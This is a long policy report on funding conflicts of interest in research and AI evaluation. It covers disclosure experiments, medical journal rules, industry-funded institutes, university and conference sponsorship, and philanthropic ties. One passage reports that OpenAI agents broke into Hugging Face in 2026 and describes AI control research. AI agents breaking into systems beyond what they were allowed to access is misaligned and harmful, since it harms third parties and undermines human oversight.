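| Contract terms that protect publication | Suppression or editing of results | The cooperation of companies that refuse the terms | The company still picks the question and may not renew |
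| Arm's-length fund | The payer's choice of researchers, and much of the threat to withdraw | Administration and slow negotiation | The payers control the board or spend through another route |
| Public funding | Company control of the money | Tax revenue | Governments have their own interests, and money doesn't buy access to closed models |
| Refusal | The tie itself | The money, data or access | The payer finds someone else to take it |

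### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosure is popular because it is easy and lets everyone keep their existing arrangements. It protects people only if they discount a paid adviser's advice by about the right amount and the adviser doesn't change the advice in response. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found problems with both assumptions.

Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the full figures. The experiment divided 147 Carnegie Mellon University students into "estimators" and "advisers". Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which held $18.16 on average, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also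 earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate, but the other two groups earned more if it was too high. A note under the advice disclosed this incentive in only one of those two groups.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
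| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators discounted the advice more, and the average gap between the advice and their guess widened from $5.17 to $7.64, but that offset only about $2.50 of the increase. Their guesses were less accurate than those of estimators who didn't know about the conflict.

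The groups were small, with 21 to 27 people in each role, and the fall in estimators' earnings (from $1.59 to $1.25 a round) narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The students also tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice sometimes moved their estimates closer to the true value. Cain therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people advised on or estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested prices $31,351 above their own private estimates when the conflict was undisclosed and $51,562 above when it was disclosed.

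Cain and his colleagues give two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel less obliged to be fair to someone who has been warned. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports some support for both, although a minority of advisers in one follow-up became more restrained after disclosure.

They also describe an experiment in which advisers recommended one of two prize draws. One draw was worth more than twice as much as the other, but some advisers gained only if the person they were advising chose the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of people took the advice if they didn't know about the conflict and 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. The people who knew trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable turning it down because that might look like an accusation. They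 felt less pressure when someone else disclosed the conflict, when they could choose in private, or when they had time to think. This pressure probably matters more for an official who meets a paid expert in person than for someone reading a paper at home.

In some later experiments, disclosure reduced bias because advisers had reputations to protect, faced penalties or worked under strong professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020) review these studies in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and argue that the advisers were often plainly lying, since their advice fell outside a range they knew contained the true value. Cain is defending his own work, but Church and Kuang, who ran one of the studies, concede that its penalties were unrealistically certain.

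Much AI testing is closer to Cain's conditions. Someone who sets a threshold slightly too low, or chooses a test that happens to miss a weakness, can easily believe the choice was reasonable, and outsiders will struggle to show otherwise. Disclosure should work better where outsiders can repeat the test, as they can with openly released models.

Evidence on disclosure from outside the laboratory is mixed. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, cite research on American laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of both branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, so it isn't obvious that patients benefited. A federal law had little effect on the average payment and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. Deck and Tracy also ran a coin-jar experiment and concluded that mandatory disclosure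 can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers must compete for clients.

Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they saw it beside advice from someone without a conflict. This happened only if both advisers' interests were disclosed, the conflicted advice was clearly biased and the two opinions arrived together. An official who gets a company-funded evaluation should therefore ask for an independent one at the same time.

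Disclosure is still useful to people who study a whole field, since nobody could have made the comparisons in the Cochrane review without funding statements. But it is a poor way to protect someone who has to act on a single piece of advice.

### A short disclosure policy

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include the editors of *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and *JAMA*, has a short rule that other fields could copy. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* asks for three things in a published article:

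- the authors' relationships and activities;
- who supported the work, and what part they played in the design, data collection, analysis, writing and decision to publish (or a statement that they played none);
- whether the authors had access to the data, and whether they still have it.

Editors and reviewers also have to disclose their ties, and deliberately hiding a tie counts as misconduct. Authors used to decide for themselves which ties might be a conflict of interest. ICMJE's *A Disclosure Form for Work Submitted to Medical Journals* (2020) proposed a checklist that leaves that judgement to readers. The form covers all support for the paper itself and other ties from the past 36 months, according to the European Association of Science Editors' *Declaration of competing interests*.

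The weak point is enforcement. ICMJE used to list journals that claimed to follow its recommendations, but it dropped the list in April 2025 because many of the journals did not follow them and it had no way to check. It has since revised its guidance on agreements with sponsors and added a section on authors' access to data (ICMJE, 2026).

A version of ICMJE's disclosure form for AI research would need to mention computing credits and model access by name, and ask what the funder can see. ICMJE's question about authors' access to data would not have revealed the main problem with FrontierMath, because its authors had all the data and OpenAI had most of it too.

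### Recusal, cooling-off periods and the right to publish

ICMJE asks reviewers, and editors who make final decisions, to recuse themselves if there is potential for bias. This leaves a lot to the judgement of the person with the tie. If Cain and Banker are right that most bias is unintentional, the people who most need to step aside may not realise it. A committee should therefore list in advance the ties that require recusal, such as a grant from a company whose product the decision affects.

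Recusal can also remove the person who knows most about the subject. Letting that person answer questions but not vote, as the American cardiology bodies do, is a reasonable compromise. This compromise won't help if half the committee has the same funder, because the members who can vote may be no more independent than the one who can't.

Cooling-off periods can leave financial conflicts of interest in place, a problem that is particularly common in AI. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that evaluators may recruit from AI companies, and that former employees usually can't sell their shares for some time. Someone could complete a one-year cooling-off period and still own a large stake in the company under test. It would be better to start the period when the person sells the shares. Requiring a cooling-off period for evaluators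 who leave to join AI companies makes hiring harder, since an engineer may not want a job that rules out the best-paid employers for a year or two.

Contract terms guard against a different danger, that the funder will suppress or rewrite a result. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to avoid agreements, including those with non-profit sponsors, that limit their access to the study's data or their freedom to analyse and publish it. Journals may ask to see the agreement in confidence, a practice worth copying because it lets someone other than the researcher and the company check the terms. But a company that can't block a report can still choose the question and decline to renew the contract.

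### Two funds that took industry money

An arm's-length fund is meant to take those decisions away from the funder. How well this works depends heavily on the fund's rules, as two American bodies illustrate. Both used industry money to study whether the industry's products made people ill.

A 1977 law required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions, but the companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other and produced what Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls "dueling, defensive science". After talks between the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives, the Health Effects Institute opened in 1980 to study air pollution. Its funding typically comes in balanced shares from the EPA and the vehicle industry, according to the institute's *HEI Sponsors*.

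The Council for Tobacco Research began in the 1950s as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* says cigarette companies set it up on the advice of a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, which told them to call for more research instead of denying the link between smoking and cancer. A board of outside scientists advised on its grants, and SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* quotes the council's promise that grantees would have "complete scientific freedom".

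The Los Angeles Times article *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994) reported, based on internal documents, that lawyers for the major cigarette firms bypassed the scientific board and gave "special project" grants to scores of scientists and organisations in the 1970s and 1980s. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined the lawyers' role in choosing projects, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) argued in court that the lawyers recommended projects and the companies approved them.

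Harmon McAllister, the Council's former scientific director, testified for the tobacco companies in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D* that he had authority to decide which grants to fund, on the scientific board's advice. That may well be true of the ordinary grants. But in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, decided eight years after the Council was dissolved, Judge Kessler (2006) found that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government alleged. She treated the special projects as part of joint research that executives and lawyers directed.

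| Question | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | The EPA and vehicle makers | Cigarette companies |
| Who approves the governing board? | Both sponsors | Nobody outside the industry had to |
| Who picks the projects? | A research committee that the board appoints without sponsor approval | The scientific director for ordinary grants, company lawyers for special projects |
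| Who may stop publication? | No sponsor; the institute publishes all results | Lawyers could hide special projects behind legal privilege, according to SourceWatch |
| Does it take positions? | Not on policy | It issued press releases and ran public relations |

The claim about legal privilege comes from SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*, a wiki article in a collection funded by an anti-smoking foundation, so it warrants more caution than the court's finding.

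The institute's sponsors can influence its five-year research priorities, and the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Update* (2020) shows that two new directors joined only after both sponsors had approved them. Either sponsor can therefore block a candidate, which may favour uncontroversial people, but neither can fill the board with its friends. The sponsors don't choose the studies or review the results, and because the institute publishes everything, they can't bury an unwelcome finding.

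Most of this description comes from Greenbaum, who was the institute's president, and it doesn't prove that the research is unbiased. There is some evidence that both sides trust the institute. The EPA, industry and Congress called for a reanalysis of two major air pollution studies, and the institute carried it out with access to all the data. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* describes the same separation for research that ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton help fund.

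A scientific board alone is not enough, since the Council had one. A fund also needs a rule that no money may bypass the board and an outside auditor who can check every payment.

### What a bad report costs the evaluator

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $10 million a year and gets 60% of it from one company. If there is a 50% chance that the company will withdraw its funding after an unfavorable report, the expected loss from publishing one is $10 million × 0.6 × 0.5, or $3 million.

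Now suppose five companies contribute equally to a fund that none of them controls, and the fund pays the evaluator's whole $10 million budget. The criticised company can leave the fund but can't make it drop the evaluator, so suppose the probability that it leaves is only 0.1. The evaluator's expected loss is $10 million × 0.2 × 0.1, or $0.2 million.

| Arrangement | Loss if support ends | Probability | Expected loss |
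| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company pays 60% | $6 million | 0.5 | $3 million |
| Five companies each pay 20% directly | $2 million | 0.5 | $1 million |
| Five companies pay equally into a fund none controls | $2 million | 0.1 | $0.2 million |
| The same fund, but all five leave together | $10 million | 0.1 | $1 million |

The loss is 15 times smaller in the third row than in the first. Spreading the cost reduces it by a factor of three, and the lower chance of departure reduces it by a factor of five. An evaluator with five separate clients therefore gains something, but most of the benefit comes from the fund's rules.

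All the probabilities are invented, and 0.1 is optimistic if a company can stop paying whenever it likes. The last row shows another danger. AI companies share many interests, so a report that embarrasses one may annoy the rest. A binding commitment to pay for several years would lower both risks, at least until it is close to expiring.

### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund of this kind for AI. Leading companies would each pay in about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Their figures for that spending range from $19 billion to $100 billion a year per company, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, comparable to what a large American company pays its auditor. A company that invested $200 billion would owe $100 million.

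An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would need good security and a record of this kind of testing, and those working with a single company would rotate after a set period. The plan also includes a protected channel for reporting interference and penalties for companies that retaliate.

Their suggestion for starting the fund is more doubtful. They want the Frontier Model Forum to bring in the founding members and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. The Forum describes itself as an "industry-supported non-profit", and its listed members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are some of the companies the fund's assessors would have to test. Even if the Forum never interfered, a reader could reasonably wonder whether it had chosen assessors its members liked.

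Koivula and Tlaie don't propose that the Forum run the fund. They cite the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent management, because the Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran it at first. But according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum has managed the fund itself since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, a month before the proposal appeared. Nobody needed to plan a takeover, because the industry body was the obvious replacement when the administrator closed.

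The risk is easy to reduce. The Forum could collect the first contributions and hand them to a body whose founding documents forbid any transfer back to the Forum, and which names a successor in case the administrator closes. Following the Health Effects Institute's example, a government could also pay part of the budget and approve the board jointly with the companies. The plan still wouldn't make companies join, and paying an assessor doesn't give it access to a model. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access, but a company could pay its full contribution and still offer very little access.

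### Public money and refusal

With public funding, the company no longer pays for the work. This suits questions that no company wants to pay for, and work that may not require privileged access, such as testing the tests themselves. But a government that promotes its national AI industry may not welcome bad news about it either. A public funder also needs to reserve some money for people and methods that companies have not supported, or its grants may reinforce the companies' earlier choices.

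Refusing the money is the only safeguard that ends the tie to the funder. *How research institutions are protecting themselves from the tobacco industry's fake science* (2025), a conference abstract, reviewed public conflict-of-interest policies and found that 18 of the 23 universities it identified (78%) strictly prohibit tobacco funding. Others allow exceptions for some disciplines. The search was for institutions with relevant policies, so the 78% is not an estimate for all universities.

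Refusing a grant can be expensive. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* describes a basic biology institute in California, which the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner was helping to start with a grant from Philip Morris of $15 million a year for 15 years, or $225 million in total. Refusing the money would have protected the institute's reputation, but would probably have made little difference to what anyone learned about cigarettes, because the institute did not study smoking.

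The case for refusing a funder's money is stronger when the research concerns the funder's product. Even then, the most scrupulous researchers may refuse and leave the work to less scrupulous ones. An AI evaluator that refuses all dealings with a company may also have no model to test.

### Deciding what to do about one tie

These steps start with the cheapest questions, and most ties won't need all of them.

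1. Write down who provides what, how much it is worth, when it ends and what conditions apply. If a contract forbids publishing this, change the contract or refuse the tie.
2. Ask whether the provider, or anyone behind it, gains from a particular finding. If not, disclose the tie and stop.
3. Check whether the provider can edit, delay or stop publication, or see test questions that should be secret. Remove those powers by contract. If the provider won't agree, refuse.
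4. If the tie belongs to one person and others can make the decision, keep that person out of it.
5. Estimate the expected loss after an unwelcome finding. If the recipient would have to dismiss staff or abandon a project, get the money in advance, reduce the provider's share, or use an arm's-length fund.
6. If the provider chose the question or the researcher, get a second study from someone it didn't choose before relying on the result.
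7. If a serious risk remains, refuse, unless nobody else can do the work. In that case, accept the tie and don't call the result independent.

The professor with a company grant and a seat on the standards committee would move on from step 2 to step 3, because her funder gains from a lenient robustness test. Her contract satisfies step 3 if it lets her publish freely. Under step 4, she could explain the options to the committee but wouldn't vote on the threshold. Her students' computing credits are the harder problem. The university could ask the company to commit them for the full three years, or it could promise to replace them if the company withdraws. The ministry should put its question about the threshold to someone who neither takes the company's money nor helped to write the standard.

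## Universities and conferences: rules for accepting company money

A university can settle many of these questions before any money arrives, because it usually signs the agreement. Two deals from 2019 are documented well enough to compare. Facebook paid for an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research, shared the cost of a research programme on fairness in AI.

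### Facebook's gift to Munich

Facebook (2019) announced an initial $7.5 million over five years for the new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). According to the university's announcement, *Facebook supports research at TUM* (IEAI), the support came "without further specifications". The institute was to write guidelines on AI ethics for society, industry and legislators, so Facebook would be paying for advice to the people who make the laws that apply to it.

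The institute's director, the business ethics professor Christoph Lütge, defended the arrangement in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*. He said a written agreement left the institute "entirely free" to choose its research, and that he would not have taken part otherwise. The institute would look for other funders and keep Facebook employees off its advisory board. Lütge expected less pressure to win a second grant because the gift would pay for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, not permanent professors.

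The last argument is weaker than it looks, because temporary contracts protect the university's budget but not its junior researchers. A professor with a permanent post can annoy Facebook without losing the job, while a postdoc whose contract is about to end needs someone to pay for the next one.

Some critics worried more about publicity than about the research. In *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert* ("Why Facebook is financing an institute for ethics in Munich"), the journalist Chris Köver called the gift a successful piece of marketing. Raja Chatila, a robotics professor in Paris, thought companies could legitimately fund research on ethics but said this should not count as "absolution". Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology warned universities about "ethics washing", in which companies try to stave off regulation by claiming to act ethically, though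 she added that she didn't know enough about the institute to judge it. Lütge accepted that Facebook's reputation might benefit but saw nothing wrong with that if the institute's work also made algorithms fairer or safer.

Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government how the university would protect the institute's independence. The science ministry replied that Facebook could have no influence (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019*, 2019). Six months later she asked for the wording of the contract. The ministry repeated its assurance, which was based on what the university had told it, but admitted that it did not have the exact text (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019).

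In *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2019), the German federal government told members of the Left party that it had no details of the agreement and that each university decides for itself whether to accept private money. It also had no systematic overview of company-funded AI research at universities.

Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University of Applied Sciences, later wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the contract required the university to get Facebook's written approval before appointing a different director. A director has a lot of influence over which projects get money, though funders often back a particular person and may only want such a clause to keep that person in place. If Kreiss is right, Facebook had no say over individual studies but could block a successor it disliked, and the ministry had vouched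 for the deal without being able to check it.

The institute's funding has since broadened. IEAI now lists corporate partners, research agencies, the university and the Bavarian government as funding sources, and names Meta (Facebook's parent company) and Fujitsu among its past and current supporters. It therefore has less to lose by upsetting any one of them. In one funding round, IEAI awarded more than €1.3 million over three years to seven projects, on topics such as education, the legal sector, mining, transport and the effect of AI on behaviour. It did not name social media as a topic, although the project on behaviour could cover it. Seven projects are too few to show whether Facebook's interests affected the choice.

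The university has also kept its links with the company. In December 2023 it joined the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta started to promote open-source AI, according to TUM's *Trustworthy AI* (2023). This is only weak evidence that the gift bought goodwill, because Yale, Berkeley and ETH Zurich also joined.

### The National Science Foundation and Amazon

The American programme was larger. The Star's *Amazon's role in co-sponsoring research on fairness in AI draws mixed reaction* (2019) put it at $20 million over three years, and Pulse 2.0's *Amazon And NSF Are Committing $10 Million Each For Fairness In AI Research* reported that Amazon and the NSF would each pay half. Some researchers welcomed the money as a sign that companies were taking fairness seriously. Others pointed out that recipients would have to scrutinise the technology of Amazon and its competitors.

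The foundation addressed this objection in the programme's rules. The 2021 version, the National Science Foundation's *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, offered $600,000 to $1 million per project for up to three years. Amazon could not take part in the review, watch it or see the proposals. It received only totals, such as the number of proposals in each rating category, and then the winners' names and budgets so that it could pay its share.

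Amazon's staff could advise a project only if the researchers wanted them to, and the researchers could ignore the advice. Researchers had to publish their results promptly, though they could hold back data and software long enough to file a patent application. They also had to acknowledge both funders.

In return, Amazon got publicity and rights to use the teams' work. Each team that patented an invention had to give both funders a free, worldwide licence to it, which they could pass on to others. Teams also had to release their code under permissive licences. The rules excluded licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Amazon could therefore build the software into a closed product, as could its competitors.

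These rules kept Amazon out of choosing projects, but Amazon still dealt directly with the researchers afterwards. The foundation and Amazon each paid the winners under a separate agreement, which each managed at its own discretion. Amazon could require phone calls, site visits and reports in its own format, although the foundation told researchers not to share anything confidential. At the Health Effects Institute, car makers pay the institute, and scientists have no separate contract with a car maker. A similar arrangement would have given the researchers Amazon funded one less reason to worry about annoying the company.

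The rules also limited which questions researchers could study. The foundation expected funded projects to "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems", and every project needed some computational innovation and a lead researcher with expertise in computer science. A plan to make face recognition more accurate for people with dark skin fits that description well, but a study of whether the police should use face recognition at all does not. This wording may not have come from Amazon, because the foundation has its own reasons to promote computer science.

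The National Science Foundation's list of funded projects also understates these awards because its budgets include only the foundation's share, according to the foundation's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. If the foundation and Amazon split the funding equally for each project, a $1 million project would appear as $500,000.

The foundation called for proposals in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The last round funded 13 projects, according to Amazon Science, the company's research website. The foundation has since archived the programme. In its 2021 rules, the foundation also directed researchers to the Amazon Research Awards, which Amazon runs. A professor could therefore hold a foundation award that Amazon had no part in choosing and also apply for one that Amazon controlled.

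### What to settle before signing

The American deal was safer, mainly because someone other than the company chose the projects. Neither deal is a complete model, so the last column lists terms a university could ask for.

| Decision | Munich | NSF and Amazon | Safer term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the projects? | The institute, though Kreiss reports that Facebook had to approve any new director | The foundation, after peer review | The company has no say over the projects or the people who choose them |
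| Who approves the deal? | The university alone | The university, with each funder separately | A university office that gets none of the money |
| What becomes public? | The total and general assurances | The main conditions, but not Amazon's share of each award | The full contract and every payment |
| What about people who also work for the company? | None on the advisory board | They may join only through a main job elsewhere | The same, with their pay and shares disclosed |
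| What happens to doctoral students? | The gift pays for temporary posts | Amazon may host them as interns | The university guarantees their pay if the company leaves |

Publishing the full contract would have done the most good in Munich. The university could have shown that Kreiss was wrong, or it would have had to defend the clause about the director. If it had known the contract would be public, it might also have refused the clause. Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep technical details or prices confidential, but a contract for an ethics research gift should contain few of either.

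Researchers who work for both a university and a company are harder to deal with. The foundation let Amazon employees, consultants and contractors take part if their main job was elsewhere and they acted "strictly in their capacity" in that job. This makes it clear who is responsible for the work, but the person still draws an Amazon salary and may own Amazon shares. The rule also covered only current relationships, so someone who had left Amazon a month earlier, or was hoping to join it, could apply without restriction.

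Doctoral students have the least power to refuse a funder and the most to lose if the money stops. Suppose a gift pays ten students $60,000 a year each, and none has more than two years left. A reserve of $1.2 million, or 16% of a gift the size of Facebook's, would let all of them finish. The university could ask the company to pay the reserve in advance. A professor who knows her students can finish has much less to worry about when she publishes a result the company dislikes.

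Some universities already have general rules. *Who's Shaping Tomorrow's AI Ethics?* (Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, 2025) mentions disclosure requirements at Berkeley's computing division and a declaration of independence from funders at Stanford HAI, but argues that colleges have no standard way to review how company money affects research on AI ethics. A declaration of independence is hard to assess without seeing the funding contracts, as the Bavarian ministry's replies showed.

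### Conferences and their sponsors

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and technology companies sponsor most of the big ones. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* examined the sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2021. The ten companies that supported the most conferences included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company DeepMind. Among the most frequent and generous sponsors, only the National Science Foundation came from outside the industry, and it typically gave between $15,000 and $25,000.

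The largest conference sponsors often gave more than $50,000. At CHI 2021, a conference on how people use computers, that sum bought 34 benefits. Top sponsors could typically expect private meeting rooms and access to a database of attendees looking for jobs. The exact sums are often secret. For example, a "Platinum" sponsor of one database conference might have given anything from $16,000 to $31,999.

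Princeton CITP concluded that it may be unrealistic to expect computer scientists to refuse company money altogether, and instead recommended higher standards and more transparency about sponsorship. It based this partly on a claim that 84% of computer science professors receive some industry funding. That figure matches the broad measure in the Grey Hoodie study, which counted even internships from decades ago. If the figure comes from that study, it greatly overstates how many professors depend on company money now.

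Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who has helped run several conferences, disputed the word "controls" in a comment on the analysis, saying he saw no evidence that sponsors set the research agenda. He said registration fees covered all the core costs of those conferences, and sponsors' money went to extras such as student travel grants, which the organisers could cut if a company withdrew. Another commenter added that the companies mostly want to recruit and spend far more on hiring researchers than on sponsorship.

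If Dietterich's experience is typical, conferences could give up sponsors more easily than the Princeton analysis suggests. They would have to charge more or pay for fewer students to attend, and students from poorer universities would probably lose the most. Sponsors are more likely to gain influence through jobs than through the programme, so a conference that wants to limit their influence should look first at the private meetings and the database of job seekers.

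FAccT had the most public dispute about a sponsor. The Abdallas reported in 2020 that it had received money from a large technology company every year, according to VentureBeat. In December 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, and early in 2021 it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethics team with Gebru. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021. Suspending one sponsor after a scandal doesn't settle which sponsors a conference should accept.

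In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to declare financial conflicts of interest and to discuss the potential effects of their work on society. The present rule is better suited to AI because it also covers in-kind support, but it doesn't cover the conference's own income. A conference could publish a page listing what each sponsor paid, what the money bought and what the sponsor received.

### Moving AI ethics elsewhere, or refusing the money

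Some researchers doubt that better terms are enough. At NeurIPS in 2020 the computer scientist Rediet Abebe said she would refuse Google's money. She accepted that one person might keep funding and research apart, but argued that if many people take money from the same source, the whole field will shift towards work that serves the funder. Her argument is close to Holman and Bruner's about selection, and it means a university can't judge a gift only by the recipient's honesty.

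The Abdallas suggested making AI ethics a separate field from computer science, much as bioethics is separate from medicine and biology. In a computer science department, the colleagues who vote on an ethicist's hiring and promotion may depend on company grants. A separate department would remove that pressure. It would also make it easier to set a stricter funding rule for ethicists without cutting off company money to everyone who builds robots or databases.

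A department separate from computer science still needs its own rules on company money, because a company can fund philosophers as easily as engineers. The institute Facebook funded in Munich was led by a professor of business ethics and belonged to a centre for the study of technology and society, not to the computer science faculty. A separate department also needs people who can test AI systems, and they may be hard to keep if the equipment and most of their technical colleagues are in another building.

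A few institutes go further and avoid company money. Gebru and Alex Hanna, who had also worked at Google, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do research free from the influence of large technology companies. Foundations such as Ford and MacArthur helped pay for its launch. The AI Now Institute, which the former Google employee Meredith Whittaker co-founded, also relies heavily on foundations.

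These institutes can criticise a company without risking their budgets, but they depend on a few foundations whose priorities can change. They also have little leverage when they need data or access to a closed model, so some kinds of research are much easier for them, such as interviewing the people an AI system affects or testing openly released models.

Dietterich thinks governments and foundations should provide steady funding for the most contentious topics, including who gains and who loses power when companies deploy AI widely. He described the National Science Foundation as fairly well insulated from politics, but that was before the US government began using research grants to pressure universities.

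### Data and computing power without a company's permission

A university that refuses every company gift may still need data that only companies have, and Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act offers one way to get it. The article covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed who funds the research and will publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it asks the company for the data. The company can request changes if access would create a security risk or expose trade secrets, but it can't choose the researchers.

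This could give outsiders the data they have lacked on what social media algorithms show people. The detailed procedure took effect on 29 October 2025. A separate part of the article covers data that is already public, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

Article 40 covers platforms and search engines, not AI models as such, so a chatbot developer has no duty under it unless its service qualifies as one. Its requirement that researchers be independent of commercial interests could also exclude many computer science professors if regulators read it strictly. Regulators would have to decide whether a professor with a Google grant may study TikTok, and whether a grant that ended two years ago still counts.

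The main American substitute for computing power supplied directly by companies is the National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies, and companies including Nvidia and Microsoft contributed computing power and other resources. Researchers apply to a public programme instead of asking a company for help. In 2025 the foundation invited organisations to bid to run a longer-term version.

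The programme makes researchers less dependent on any one company, but it still depends on the companies as a group. A company that dislikes a study can't easily punish its author, but it can contribute less the next year, which would leave every researcher in the programme with fewer resources. The foundation could reduce that risk by asking companies to commit resources for several years and by buying enough computing power itself to let projects finish if a contributor leaves.

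## Philanthropic money and donors who own shares in AI companies

Researchers who refuse company money usually need charitable funding. In AI safety (research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm), that funding often comes from Coefficient Giving, which finds and recommends grants for wealthy donors and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has directed about $7 billion since 2014, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Most of that came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Global health has received the largest share, but Moskovitz is also the biggest funder of AI safety non-profits. He was an early investor in Anthropic, so researchers with a Coefficient grant may have an indirect tie to a company they study.

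### Why charities pay for this work

Companies have little reason to fund research that might delay their products, and governments have been slow to fund it instead. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defended the role of charities in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that nobody should want companies to regulate themselves. Charities can train experts whom regulators may later hire.

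Berger's best example is Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient helped to start. In November 2025 Coefficient gave it about $36.6 million for work that included "AI control", which is research on how to use AI systems safely even if they try to get around their restrictions. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and the evaluator METR to investigate. TNW reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises. Berger says organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without charitable money.

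Redwood was investigating OpenAI, and its indirect tie was to Anthropic. A foundation that holds Anthropic shares could gain from a report that damaged OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. There is no sign that this affected the investigation, but the tie belongs on a list of Redwood's interests.

### What happened to the Anthropic shares

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and that neither the couple nor the foundation owns a stake in OpenAI. He also served as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board.

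In early 2025 the couple moved the Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) also describes the transfer and values the stake at $500 million.

The public record is less clear about which non-profit received the shares.

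| Question | What the couple or their representatives have said | What outsiders still can't check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the shares? | Moskovitz said in September 2026 that they are "entirely in our foundation" | The name of the non-profit, which the couple's spokesman declined to give in November |
| Does Coefficient own them? | Berger said they did not go to Coefficient | Whether Coefficient's staff advise the owner on when to sell |
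| How large is the stake? | The spokesman did not dispute that it is worth billions | The exact holding, which Forbes put at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic |

The September statements come from Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The spokesman's refusal is in a New York Times article of 19 November 2026, which Jacobine (2026) reproduces at length in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. "Our foundation" most naturally means Good Ventures. Good Ventures' tax filing lists hundreds of public stocks by name but groups private investments under general headings, so it doesn't settle the matter.

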